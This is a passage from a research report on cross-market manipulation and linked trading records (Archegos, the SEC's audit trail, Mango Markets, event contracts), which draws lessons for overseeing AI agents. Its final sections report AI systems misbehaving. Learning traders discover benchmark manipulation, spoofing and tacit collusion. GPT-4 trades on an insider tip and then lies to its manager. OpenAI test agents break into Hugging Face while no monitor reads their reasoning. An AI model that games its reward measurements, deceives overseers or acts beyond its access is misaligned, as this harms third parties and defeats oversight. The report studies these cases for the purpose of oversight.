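A new Archegos swap led a bank to buy shares, which pushed up the share price and the value of the swaps Archegos already held. Archegos could use those gains to support more swaps. The trigger and the target were the same kind of contract, so Archegos didn't need to lose on one trade to gain on another. But its positions were hard to exit, because selling would reverse the rise. Amaranth had a similar problem in May 2006, when it tried to take profits on positions it had largely bid up itself and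 found few buyers.

Archegos collapsed in March 2021, after shares of the media company ViacomCBS, one of its largest holdings, fell and the firm could not meet its banks' margin calls. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, Nomura about $2.9 billion, and Morgan Stanley and UBS somewhat under $1 billion each. Banks that sold quickly generally did better. Investors sued Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs for insider trading, but a federal appeals court rejected the claims in September 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Prevail in Archegos-Tied Claims Appeal* (2025) reported. The court held that the banks had dealt with Archegos at arm's length and owed it no fiduciary duty.

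A New York jury convicted Hwang on 10 July 2024. According to Law360's case history, *USA v. Hwang*, prosecutors said he had lied to banks to obtain billions of dollars in loans and used them to manipulate share prices. His lawyer argued that the trading was disastrous but legal, and got a former Archegos trader to agree that a television interview by Oprah Winfrey had at one point lifted ViacomCBS's shares. The point about the interview is fair, because it is hard to separate one buyer's effect on a price from other influences, but it does less to answer the charge that Hwang lied to the banks.

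Hwang was sentenced to 18 years in prison in November 2024, and Patrick Halligan, the firm's finance chief, to eight years in January 2025. A lawyer at Morrison Foerster (2024) expected both men to appeal and thought they had viable arguments about what counts as manipulation, but doubted they would succeed. Law360 lists no appeal ruling up to its latest entry, in December 2025, which covers Hwang's request to cancel his restitution order because the judge's clerk had accepted a job with a law firm representing Morgan Stanley.

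### Reporting swap positions after Archegos

When Archegos failed, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, still had no central record of swaps on individual companies' shares. The Dodd-Frank Act had called for such a record more than ten years earlier. Dealers began reporting these swaps to central databases in November 2021, under rules the SEC had written well before the collapse. The public can see the prices and sizes in these reports, but not the parties' names.

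In December 2021, the SEC proposed going further by requiring anyone with a large position in such swaps to disclose it publicly by the next business day. For swaps on shares, the threshold could have been $300 million or lower. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

A second proposal, from 2022, would have counted holders of some cash-settled derivatives as owners of the underlying shares when deciding who must disclose a stake above 5%. It left out the type of swap Archegos used because the SEC expected the first proposal to cover those swaps. In 2023 the SEC replaced the second proposal with guidance on how existing rules apply.

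The central databases let the SEC add up one client's reported swaps across several dealers, which it could not do in March 2021. To see the client's whole position, it would still have to match those swaps with shares, options and futures held elsewhere. The SEC's main record of share and options trading leaves out futures and swaps, and reports of swaps on broad share indices go to the CFTC. The banks, which decide how much margin to demand, cannot look up a client's swaps with their competitors, so they still have to ask the client, as Archegos's banks did.

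## The US Consolidated Audit Trail and other linked trading records

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is the SEC's main record of trading in shares and options. It tracks orders across brokers and exchanges, and it collected 154 trillion events in 2024. It is the most ambitious attempt so far to link trading records, so its design and problems are good evidence of what linking them involves.

### From the flash crash to a shared record

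On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in one afternoon. The SEC and the CFTC did not publish their full account until 30 September. FINRA (2026), the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, says the SEC concluded that the data available then was insufficient to "accurately or comprehensively reconstruct" that day's order books, the lists of unfilled orders at each venue.

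Regulators had many sets of records, but each covered only part of the market. FINRA's audit trail included its members' orders in listed shares but left out activity on the exchanges and all options. Another source, the "blue sheets", listed completed trades but no orders, so it was little help against spoofing, in which a trader places orders to mislead others and cancels them before they are filled.

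The SEC proposed a single audit trail on 26 May 2010, according to the timeline in its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. This was only 20 days after the crash, so the idea was probably older. The SEC adopted Rule 613 on 11 July 2012, requiring the exchanges and FINRA to write a joint plan and build the system. They reported that they had finished in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

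### One order through the system

Suppose an investment manager asks a broker to buy 10,000 shares. The broker sends an order for 6,000 to one exchange and an order for 4,000 to another, and later divides the shares between two of the manager's client accounts. The broker and both exchanges report what they did, and the CAT's operator, a FINRA subsidiary, links the reports.

| Event | Who reports it | What joins it to other records |
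|---|---|---|
| The order for 10,000 shares arrives | Broker | The broker's order number and an account code |
| 6,000 shares go to exchange A | Broker and exchange A | Routed order number AB_0001 |
| 4,000 shares go to exchange B | Broker and exchange B | Routed order number AB_0002 |
| The orders trade | Exchanges A and B | Each exchange's own order number |
| The shares go into two client accounts | Broker | The account codes |

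The operator matches the broker's record of sending AB_0001 with exchange A's record of receiving it, and does the same for AB_0002. It then gives every event in the chain the same number, so a regulator can retrieve the order's whole history at once.

The two firms' identifiers must match exactly. According to guidance from the CAT NMS Plan, the agreement under which the exchanges and FINRA run the system, if a broker sends AB_0001 and the recipient reports AB001, the system marks the event as unlinked. A regulator would then see an order leave one firm and an order arrive at another, with no link between them.

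Exchanges also use different formats, so brokers need a guide to which fields to fill in for each one. The CAT NMS Plan's *Order and Quote Routing Field Mapping Between CAT and Exchanges* (2026) reached version 2.18 in May. Its last four updates, all made within less than a year, added two new exchanges, changed the name of a third and accounted for another's move to a new trading platform. Joining records therefore requires continual maintenance, and linking the logs of several AI systems will probably require it too.

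Having both the sender and the recipient report each order is expensive, and some trading firms want to drop the duplicate reports of orders sent to exchanges. The SEC has asked whether one report would be enough. But the second report provides a check, because a firm that leaves an order out of its own report cannot remove it from the recipient's records.

The last step, linking trades to client accounts, is weaker than the others. According to a 2020 SEC order reproduced by vLex, a broker files a separate report when it places shares in a client's account, whether or not it carried out the trades. The plan does not require that report to refer to particular orders or trades. If the broker bought the same stock for several managers that day, a regulator may have to use accounts, times and quantities to work out whose order produced which shares.

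### Clocks, corrections and delay

The number chain gives the sequence of events within one order, but a regulator has to rely on clocks to compare the timing of two unrelated orders. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), a rule that the SEC proposed in November 2026 would require most firms' clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time. Clocks that record only manual orders and allocations would have to stay within one second. Firms would check their clocks before the market opened and again during the day.

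Two clocks that each meet the 50-millisecond limit can still differ by 100 milliseconds, so an order recorded 80 milliseconds before another broker's may have arrived after it. This would hardly matter for the trading SEBI described in India, which lasted minutes or hours. But when an algorithm at one firm reacts within a few milliseconds to an order at another, the joined records may show the reaction before the order that prompted it.

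Regulators also have to wait for the data. The deadlines, in Eastern Time, are:

| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| Next day, 8 a.m. | Brokers and exchanges submit their reports |
| Next day, noon | The operator tells them about errors from its first checks |
| Day 2, 8 a.m. | Regulators get the raw data |
| Day 3, 8 a.m. | Firms submit corrections |
| Day 6, 8 a.m. | Regulators get the corrected and linked data |

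The system is therefore built for investigation after the event. A regulator could not use the linked records to stop a trader from pushing a price that same afternoon, and a scheme tied to one expiry day would be over before the records were linked.

In 2025 the exchanges suggested a faster and cheaper timetable that would have given firms less time to fix mistakes. Brokers objected that the records would become less accurate, and the exchanges did not formally propose the change.

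### Who placed the order

A trader who uses three brokers has three unrelated accounts, so the system also needs a way to identify the customer. For individuals, the broker converts a social security number or similar tax number into a code and sends only the code to an isolated database, which converts it again into the customer identifier that regulators use. The same tax number produces the same identifier at every broker, but the number itself never enters the CAT.

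The second conversion is useful because there are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers. Anyone who knew the first formula could run all of them through it and list which number produced each code.

FINRA says it has found cases in which the identifier was the only apparent connection between accounts at different brokers. It says it has also used the identifier to clear people whose trading looked suspicious in one account but made sense alongside their other trades. FINRA gives no count of either kind of case, and it is an interested party because one of its subsidiaries operates the system. But its account is fairly specific, and brokers' groups that wanted a cheaper system also argued for keeping the identifier, because they expected regulators to send them far more questions without it.

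Foreign customers may end up with several identifiers if they show different government documents to different brokers, which the SEC admits could hide the extent of their trading. Even when each customer has only one identifier, it does not show that several customers are acting together, a difficulty SEBI had with Jane Street's four companies.

A separate SEC rule helps identify groups of traders under common control. Anyone who controls trading of at least $20 million or two million shares in a day, or ten times as much in a month, must register as a large trader. The total includes trading through other people or companies they control. The SEC then issues a number that the trader must give to all its brokers. The rule depends on traders declaring what they control, though brokers have some duty to watch for those who haven't registered.

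### Schemes that cross the boundary

The CAT covers shares listed on US exchanges, listed options, and shares that trade over the counter. It leaves out futures, swaps and crypto assets such as bitcoin, although a listed fund that holds bitcoin counts as a share. FINRA notes that even for a covered share, nobody has to report activity outside the exchanges and brokers subject to the rules.

In the 2010 crash that led to the CAT, selling spread across this boundary, from index futures to shares. With the CAT, regulators could have reconstructed the share trading much faster, but they would still have needed to get the futures records elsewhere.

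The Indian case shows that how much a record with the CAT's coverage can reveal depends on the instruments a trader picks. Such a record would have included Jane Street's share purchases on 17 January 2024 and its much larger options position, which would probably have been enough to reveal the pattern. The disputed purchases on 15 May 2025 were all futures, so the record would have shown the options position that stood to gain but none of the buying that allegedly moved the index.

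When a swap gains from share trades, the CAT records the trades but not the swap. It would not have recorded any of Amaranth's gas trading.

The SEC can obtain futures and swap data separately, but matching it with other records is hard. In a 2016 passage quoted in its concept release, the SEC explained that two sets of records must share sufficiently detailed fields before anyone can link them. Otherwise staff have to match the records by hand, which is slow and can introduce errors.

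The CAT also records orders and trades but not positions, which are needed for the best test for manipulation. To compare the target with the trigger, as Ledgerwood and Carpenter do, regulators must know how much a trader holds, including anything bought months earlier. For options, regulators can look up start-of-day and end-of-day positions in a separate report from the clearing house. The SEC uses such reports mostly as a starting point for deciding whom to question.

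### What the CAT costs

In 2016, the SEC estimated that running the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year. The initial 2025 budget was over $248 million. Jones Day (2025), the law firm that represented the trading firm Citadel Securities against the SEC, says that developing the CAT cost more than $1 billion. FINRA reports that it and the exchanges lent the project $915 million to build and run it.

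Most of the overrun in running costs seems to come from the number of records. The 2016 plan expected about 14.6 trillion a year, and the system received more than ten times as many in 2024. The original estimate works out at $3.80 per million records at the planned volume, and the 2025 budget at about $1.60 per million at the 2024 volume. The cost per record therefore appears to have fallen by more than half, although the budget and volume are from different years and the two counts may differ in what they include.

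Options quotes account for much of the extra volume. The number published on a typical day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025, as market makers' computers repeatedly revised their prices. Almost none of those quotes lead to a trade.

The exchanges and the SEC have therefore saved money by processing and keeping less data. They relaxed the deadlines for linking records and stopped reprocessing some late records. Under changes approved in March 2026, the exchanges may delete market makers' options quotes after six months and everything else after three years. By June, the budget for 2026 was down to about $147 million.

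The shorter retention periods could hinder slow investigations. The team that built SEBI's case started eleven months after the trades of 17 January 2024. A US team that started equally late would still have the trade records, but the options quotes around those trades might have been deleted.

FINRA warns that some savings only shift costs to brokers. If regulators cannot get an answer from the CAT, they have to ask the brokers, who must pay staff to find it. The budget does not include what brokers spend on reporting to the CAT.

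### One store of everyone's trades

The American Securities Association, a trade group that has led the opposition to the CAT's data collection, calls the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". It argues that the CAT exposes Americans to warrantless government surveillance and to hackers working for foreign states (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

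The original plan would have put names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers in the same system as the trades. The SEC dropped the most sensitive items in 2020. In February 2025 it exempted the exchanges from collecting the names, addresses and birth years of individual Americans. In January 2026 it made those exemptions permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and let the exchanges delete the personal details they already held.

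A regulator who finds suspicious trades in the CAT now sees only a code for the customer and must ask the broker for a name. This slows investigators down a little, but it also means that someone who stole the database would still need the brokers' records, or some other clue, to learn whose trades they were.

This answers a good part of the objection. The trades are still sensitive, however, because a competitor could learn a firm's strategy from its orders without knowing the firm's name, and an investor with unusual holdings might be recognisable from them. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the trade group cited an inspector general's investigation of leaked SEC case files as proof that personal data was still at risk. The leak is a reason to doubt the SEC's handling of confidential material in general, but it is weaker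 evidence about whether the CAT itself is secure.

FINRA wants to keep customers' identities permanently separate from their trading records. It proposes an automated service outside the CAT through which a regulator could submit an account code and receive the customer's details from the broker. Investigators would search the anonymous records first and request a name only after finding something that required one. I expect the same arrangement would suit linked records of AI agents' activity, since most of the people whose data appears in the logs have done nothing wrong.

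### Who pays, and on whose authority

The lawsuits have challenged both how the CAT is funded and whether it may exist at all. In 2023, the SEC approved a funding model that let exchanges pass their entire share of the cost on to their member brokers, although the original plan had expected the two groups to split the cost, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2025) observed. Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association sued. On 25 July 2025 the court threw out the funding order as arbitrary but left the CAT itself intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The court delayed the effect of its ruling so that the SEC could redo its economic analysis, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Wins Case Over SEC Audit Trail Funding* (2025).

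The SEC approved a replacement funding model in March 2026. Exchanges and FINRA together pay a third of the costs, buyers' brokers pay a third, and sellers' brokers pay a third. The exchanges may not create a new fee to pass their third on directly. The model expires in March 2028. The same two opponents have challenged it in the same court, and *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (Cotton, 2026) supports their challenge.

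A more basic objection is that Congress never authorised the government to collect a record of every investor's trades. NCLA, a civil liberties law group, argues this and also says the collection violates the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches without a warrant. It is behind *Davidson*, a separate case challenging the CAT's existence. The SEC replies that two sections of the 1934 Securities Exchange Act, on record-keeping and on the national market system, give it enough authority. No court has settled the question. In February 2026 the judge in *Davidson* extended a pause in the case until July while the SEC reviewed the system.

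On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the CAT. The proposal would repeal Rule 613, have brokers and exchanges report to the SEC or a contractor, and fund the system with money from Congress. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. Randall attributes a cut of more than $100 million in annual costs to the plan, but FINRA had already reported a cut of that size in June, so the further saving is likely to be smaller.

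The main gain would be a change in who makes the decisions. Each exchange currently has one vote, even when a single company owns several exchanges. Four groups of exchanges hold 21 of the 28 votes, and as few as two of these groups can block an important change. FINRA has one vote, although it oversees the more than 40% of share trading that takes place away from exchanges. The SEC makes many of the demands that drive up the cost, but the exchanges and brokers pay for them. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the main US brokers' association, blames this arrangement for the cost overruns.

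Funding from Congress would also make it harder to argue that Congress never approved the CAT, though it would not settle the Fourth Amendment question. The system would depend on the federal budget each year. The proposal would keep substantially the same data, so the CAT would still not cover futures and swaps.

### A lighter design in Europe

In the European Union, national regulators exchange order data instead of relying on one central database. Trading venues keep their own order books and hand them over when their regulator asks. An amendment to the Market Abuse Regulation, in force since December 2024, requires the regulators of venues with significant cross-border trading to set up a mechanism for exchanging order data.

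This leaves no single store for a thief to target, and each regulator keeps responsibility for its own venues, but nobody links the orders in advance. A French regulator following a trader into Germany and the Netherlands needs both countries' regulators to supply the data in a compatible form, and then has to join it. The CAT's broken order numbers suggest that this will take more work than the law's wording implies.

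Europe's records are wider than the CAT in one respect. National regulators already receive and exchange reports of completed trades, including trades in derivatives whose value depends on a listed share or index, even when the parties trade them privately. A regulator can therefore search these reports for a swap that would profit from a push in the share price. I think this coverage is more useful against cross-venue manipulation than the CAT's minute detail on orders, since a complete history of the orders that moved a price is of limited use without a record of the position that profited.

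### Do joined records catch more manipulation?

FINRA says the CAT has "undoubtedly" improved the detection of fraud and manipulation in US shares, but gives no before-and-after figures. Such figures would be hard to interpret, because a rise in cases after the CAT arrived could mean better detection or more misconduct, and a fall could mean deterrence or traders moving to markets the CAT does not cover.

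Aitken, Cumming and Zhan (2015), in *Exchange Trading Rules, Surveillance and Suspected Insider Trading*, compared suspected insider trading on 22 stock exchanges from 2003 to mid-2011. Exchanges with more detailed rules and surveillance had significantly fewer suspected cases, but the profit per case was higher. Surveillance may have deterred small offenders but not those who stood to gain enough to justify the risk, or traders may have switched to fewer, larger trades.

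The study gives some reason to expect better surveillance in general to deter misconduct. However, it is about insider trading, and exchanges that improve their surveillance often change other things at the same time. It also does not isolate the benefit of linking one market's records to another's.

Linking also creates false alarms. Banks and brokers run their own surveillance, often with separate checks for each product. Suppose a firm trades 20 related products and each check raises a false alarm on one trading day in a hundred. In a year of 250 trading days, the firm gets 50 false alarms. If it instead checks every pair of products, it runs 190 checks and, at the same error rate, gets 475 false alarms. Even if the new checks catch five real schemes, only about one alert in a hundred is correct, and the staff who review the alerts may stop taking them seriously.

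The firm can reduce false alarms by checking only pairs with a known link, such as an index option and the shares in the index, and by ignoring positions too small to recover the cost of moving the price. FINRA has used the customer identifier to clear suspicious trades, which suggests that linking accounts to the customers behind them can also remove false alarms, even though comparing more markets tends to add them.

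## Mango Markets, event contracts and a trading agent: moving the number that sets the payoff

Some links between markets are easy to find because a contract states them. Amaranth's swaps paid out based on NYMEX's settlement price, and anyone could read how NYMEX calculated it. An AI agent's scorer likewise turns a measurement into a reward. The crypto exchange Mango Markets used a measured price to set how much it would lend, and it lost more than $110 million in October 2022 after one trader pushed that price up.

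### The Mango Markets trades

Mango ran on Solana, a blockchain, or public ledger that many computers maintain together. Programs handled the trades and loans, and holders of Mango's token, MNGO, voted on how the exchange worked. Users could trade perpetual futures, which follow an asset's price but never expire. They could also borrow other users' deposits, up to a limit based on the value of their own account, including gains on futures they still held.

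The programs valued accounts using a current MNGO price from an oracle, a service that copies outside information onto a blockchain. The oracle combined prices from three other exchanges, where few people traded MNGO.

On 11 October 2022, a trader named Avraham Eisenberg took the following steps:

1. He funded two Mango accounts with about $5 million each.
2. One account sold the other more than 480 million MNGO perpetual futures at about 3.8 cents each.
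3. He bought MNGO tokens on the outside exchanges. The price rose more than 13-fold in 30 minutes, according to CFTC figures in FinanceFeeds' *CFTC sues game theorist Avraham Eisenberg for $110m worth “oracle manipulation”*.
4. The oracle passed the new price to Mango, whose programs recorded a huge gain for the account that had bought the futures.
5. He borrowed against that gain and withdrew the money. The total was about $116 million according to the SEC's *Avraham Eisenberg*, a notice of its civil complaint, which alleges that this effectively emptied the platform.

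The token purchases were the trigger, the oracle was the link and the futures were the target. The target was unusual, though, because Eisenberg had sold it to himself. Here is roughly what the two accounts were worth, counting 480 million futures and leaving out the loans:

| MNGO price | Account that bought | Account that sold | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 cents | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
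| 50 cents | $227 million | −$217 million | $10 million |

Together, the two accounts gained nothing from the price rise. But Mango's programs treated them as separate customers, so they lent against the first account's gain and had only a $5 million deposit to cover the second's loss. Eisenberg could abandon both accounts once he had the loans.

He also didn't need to find anyone willing to buy his futures at 50 cents, which would have been difficult. Nechepurenko points out that a manipulator may be able to profit without closing the manipulated position, for example when the price movement forces other traders to sell. On Mango, Eisenberg could do this by borrowing. Other users' deposits limited his profit, since his paper gain of over $200 million was far more than the platform could lend.

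Mango's public ledger recorded every trade, but it identified accounts by code instead of by owner. A customer identifier like the CAT's would have shown that one person held both sides of the futures trade and had no net gain to borrow against. Mango could then have refused the loan without knowing anything about the outside exchanges. But an identifier would not have stopped two people working together, or someone who bought the futures from strangers.

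### Making the price harder to move

A better price feed might have helped too. Suppose three exchanges all quote 4 cents and a trader pushes one of them to 50. The average jumps to about 19 cents, while the median, the middle of the three prices, stays at 4. The trader would have to push a second exchange to move the median. That is still cheap if hardly anyone trades there, so Nechepurenko also recommends checking how much trading each source could absorb and how far the sources disagree. The feed also needs a rule for what to do when no source is trustworthy.

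Averaging the price over time is another option. If the price had been 4 cents all day and then spent 30 minutes at 50 cents, a 24-hour average would have risen only to about 5 cents. But a slow average would also register a real crash slowly, and the exchange would meanwhile keep lending against tokens that had lost most of their value.

The designer of a scorer has an easier choice, because a program's speed does not usually change from one hour to the next. Timing the program at several times the agent cannot predict would give some protection against an agent that briefly slows the machine, though the test would take longer.

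### What the courts made of it

Eisenberg soon identified himself publicly and said everything he had done was legal. He returned about $67 million under a deal that MNGO holders voted to approve. In January 2023, the CFTC brought its first case over "oracle manipulation" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CFTC Action Against Decentralized Digital Asset Manipulation Is First of Its Kind*, 2023). *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson Regarding CFTC Action Against Market Manipulation* (2023) said that the scheme had essentially bankrupted the platform.

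In April 2024, a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. Wire fraud requires deception, and lawyers doubted there had been any. "He didn't even lie to the machine," one said in Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Fraud Conviction Undercuts Exchange Code Defense* (2024).

The trial judge, Arun Subramanian, agreed with that criticism and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud on 23 May 2025. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge found no evidence that its "borrow" button committed anyone to repay. Eisenberg had not misrepresented his collateral either, because the platform measured its value automatically. The judge threw out the two commodities convictions because Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico and prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong place. The Justice Department then had to decide whether to retry him on those charges,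 according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

Prosecutors appealed the wire fraud acquittal. In a brief filed on 22 December 2025, the latest reported step in the criminal case, they argued that to "borrow" plainly means to intend to repay. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reported that they also said Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts solvent. They also argued that there was someone to deceive, because people controlled the program and paused it after the scheme.

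The user guide is strong evidence for the prosecutors, but they still need to show a false promise or statement. The oracle accurately reported prices on the outside exchanges, and Mango accurately applied its own formula. An AI agent that slows a machine during a timed test does not make a false statement either. A company that only forbids its agents to lie or falsify records would therefore also need a rule against influencing the measurements used to score them.

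The ruling offers limited support for the view that anything a program permits is legal. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) noted that the judge considered Mango's design relevant to what Eisenberg did on Mango, but not to his trades on other exchanges, which the judge assessed by their effect on the broader market. I think the same distinction makes sense for AI agents. The rules of a test may permit an agent to do anything the test environment allows, but they cannot authorize what it does to someone else's system outside the test.

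### Bets on real-world events

An event contract usually pays $1 if something happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. The payoff depends on a fact about the world, or at least on somebody's finding about that fact. Nechepurenko distinguishes four ways to profit from these contracts other than by forecasting well, and each leaves evidence in different records.

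| Conduct | What the trader does | Records that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the price | Trades or places orders to shift the contract's price or an index | All orders, changes and cancellations, with the account behind each, plus completed trades |
| Changing the event | Makes one outcome more likely, for instance by bribing a player | Logs and alerts from the body that runs the event, messages, and links between traders and participants |
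| Interfering with how the outcome is decided | Corrupts the evidence, or the vote or dispute process that settles the contract | The history of the evidence and of every proposal, challenge, vote and payout |
| Trading on private information | Uses information that the public price does not reflect, and changes nothing | The trader's identity, duties and source, together with the pattern of trades |

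Trading on private information may be lawful, depending on where the information came from and what duties the trader owes. A large, well-timed bet can look the same in the trading records whether the bettor did careful research, received a confidential tip or bribed someone. The records are still useful for choosing whom to investigate. Nechepurenko suggests grading each alert by how much its evidence can support.

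Even the first kind of conduct can be hard to detect. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, completed trades appear on a public blockchain, but users place and cancel orders off the blockchain. An outsider can therefore measure who traded, how much and when, but cannot tell which account placed misleading orders and withdrew them.

Polymarket users had also bet on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by 15 November 2025. The contract relied on an online map from the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group. That night the map showed a Russian advance at the location that mattered for the contract, and people who had bet on a capture could collect. The advance then disappeared from the map. The institute acknowledged an unauthorised edit, and the news site 404 Media connected it to the bets, though public evidence does not establish that whoever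 made the edit had money on the outcome.

The edit did not change the front line, so in Nechepurenko's terms it interfered with how the outcome was decided. Polymarket's records could show who won and how late they bet, but finding the editor required the institute's records of map changes. The institute was not a party to the bets and had little reason to watch them.

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, found it easier to change the event itself. Bettors had put about $84,000 on which words people would say during the company's earnings call on 30 October 2025. At the end of the call, Armstrong said he had been following the bets, then read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". He treated it as a joke, and nothing suggests he profited. No improvement in how Polymarket or its competitors check outcomes would have helped the losing bettors, because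 he did say the words.

### When the cost of influence is fixed

Pushing a market price gets more expensive as the push gets larger. A bribe or an edit to a map may cost the same however much money depends on it. Nechepurenko works out what this means for a trader who borrows. If C is the trader's own money, L is the ratio of the position to that money, and Δq is the increase in the chance of winning, then:

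expected profit from influence = L × C × Δq − K − D − X

K is the direct cost of influencing the event, D is the expected cost of detection and punishment, and X is the cost of trading. If these three costs are fixed, influencing the event is profitable when L exceeds (K + D + X) / (C × Δq).

Suppose a trader can hold 10,000 contracts without borrowing and can raise the chance of the event by 20 percentage points at a total cost of $5,000. The contracts gain only $2,000 in expected value, so the trader would lose $3,000 on average. If the trader borrows enough to hold 25,000 contracts, they break even on average. With 50,000, the expected profit is $5,000.

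An exchange could not simply adopt the threshold as a safe limit on borrowing. Larger positions attract more attention and cost more to build, and other traders may adjust the price if they suspect that someone can influence the result. Nechepurenko also doesn't estimate what influence costs in sport, politics or any other field. But the formula shows why limits on position size can work even when nobody can prevent the influence. The limits have to cover linked accounts and related contracts, or traders will split their positions to get around them.

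The size of the position, N, roughly corresponds to how much of an AI agent's reward depends on one measurement. If the reward combines several measurements that the agent would have to influence separately, the agent gains less from influencing any one of them. The comparison is weaker if the agent can change them all with one act, such as editing the scoring program.

### A trading agent that learned to move a benchmark

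Eisenberg understood Mango's rules and planned his trades around them. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2023) showed that a program could find a similar strategy by trial and error.

The simulated market had many background traders and one potential manipulator. The background traders were "zero-intelligence" traders, a standard simplification in which each trader makes offers at a random distance from its own valuation and does not learn. The market's transactions determined a benchmark, a reference price of the kind that contracts elsewhere use to calculate payments. Only the manipulator held an outside position that gained or lost value with the benchmark.

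The researchers compared simple trading rules with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. The learning agent's reward was its profit, including the change in the value of its outside position. Nobody told it to manipulate anything, but it learned to trade in a way that moved the benchmark. It did worse in the market itself as a result, but the gain on its outside position more than made up for this.

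The agent could learn this without any concept of a benchmark or of manipulation, because the learning algorithm receives only the net figure. If the agent loses 30 in the market and gains 100 on the outside position, the algorithm registers a profit of 70 and makes the same trades more likely.

Manipulation reduced the combined gains from trading in the simulated market. But when Shearer and colleagues included the manipulator's outside position, manipulation increased the traders' total gains. That total omits the equal loss to whoever held the other side of the outside position. An overseer who counted only the traders in this market could conclude that manipulation had made people better off.

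The reward gave the agent a reason to move the benchmark from the start, which makes the result less surprising. If the reward had covered only profit within the market, the agent would have had no reason to accept those losses. A real trading firm cares about its total profit, so it could easily create the same incentive by accident if it trained an agent on that profit while another desk held a position tied to the same benchmark.

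### How far the simulation carries over

A simulation with such simple background traders can show that an ordinary profit objective and an ordinary learning method are enough to produce manipulation, but it can't be used to estimate how much a manipulator would earn on a real exchange. Real traders might notice an artificially high price and sell, making it more expensive to push the price up, or they might see the price rising and buy, making it cheaper. The simulated agent also received its outside position for free and faced no regulator.

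A simulated agent can also practice by repeating the same market thousands of times without losing real money, while a firm experimenting on a real exchange would pay for every mistake. An agent trained only on recorded prices could not learn this strategy, because those prices do not respond to its orders. The risk therefore depends quite heavily on whether a firm trains its agents in a simulator that models their effect on the market. A careful firm has good reason to build one, since otherwise it will underestimate its trading costs.

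Earlier experiments had similar results with other methods and other forms of manipulation. In *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?* (2020), Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most successful strategies from each round. The algorithm found a way to manipulate an artificial market, although Mizuta had not intended this. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), Byrd found that a profit-maximising agent discovered spoofing by itself.

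Byrd also tested a remedy by training a model to recognise sequences of spoofing, then reducing the agent's reward whenever its behaviour resembled them. The agent stopped spoofing and remained profitable, although it earned less than it could have by spoofing. This is encouraging, but the remedy needs examples of the forbidden conduct and access to the records where it appears. A model that recognises spoofing in one market's orders might not flag a large, honest-looking purchase that pays off elsewhere.

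*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) extends the concern from one learning trader to several. It simulated traders that had private information and learned by trial and error. They learned to hold back from competing with one another and earned more than competition would have allowed, without any agreement or communication. Sometimes they held back because aggressive trading would provoke retaliation, and sometimes because they had all learned the same overly cautious habits. This is collusion, not benchmark manipulation, but it creates a similar problem for joined records because there are no messages to find and each account's trading may look ordinary.

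Language models may not behave like these agents, since they have general training and follow written instructions. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) put them in a simulated stock market and found that they consistently followed the strategies he assigned, such as value investing or trend following. That is mild evidence that instructions can restrain a language-model trader. But Lopez-Lira was not training the models to earn more, so the experiment provides little evidence about what they would learn if they were rewarded for profit.

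Instructions were less effective in an older experiment. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4, then a leading model, manage a simulated portfolio for a struggling firm. It received a tip about a merger and had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. In most runs it bought the shares anyway, and it usually then gave its manager a different explanation. The trading record would have shown only a lucky purchase, but the model's private written reasoning mentioned the tip.

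## OpenAI's agents and the shared package repository, May to July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. The agents described what they were doing in their written reasoning, but no monitor was reading it. Hugging Face could see the break-in but couldn't tell who was behind it. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, which record their actions, tool outputs and reasoning, but it didn't connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July.

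Most of what is known about OpenAI's side comes from a technical report the company published on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, reports the findings of an outside inquiry. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

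### One service for many sandboxes

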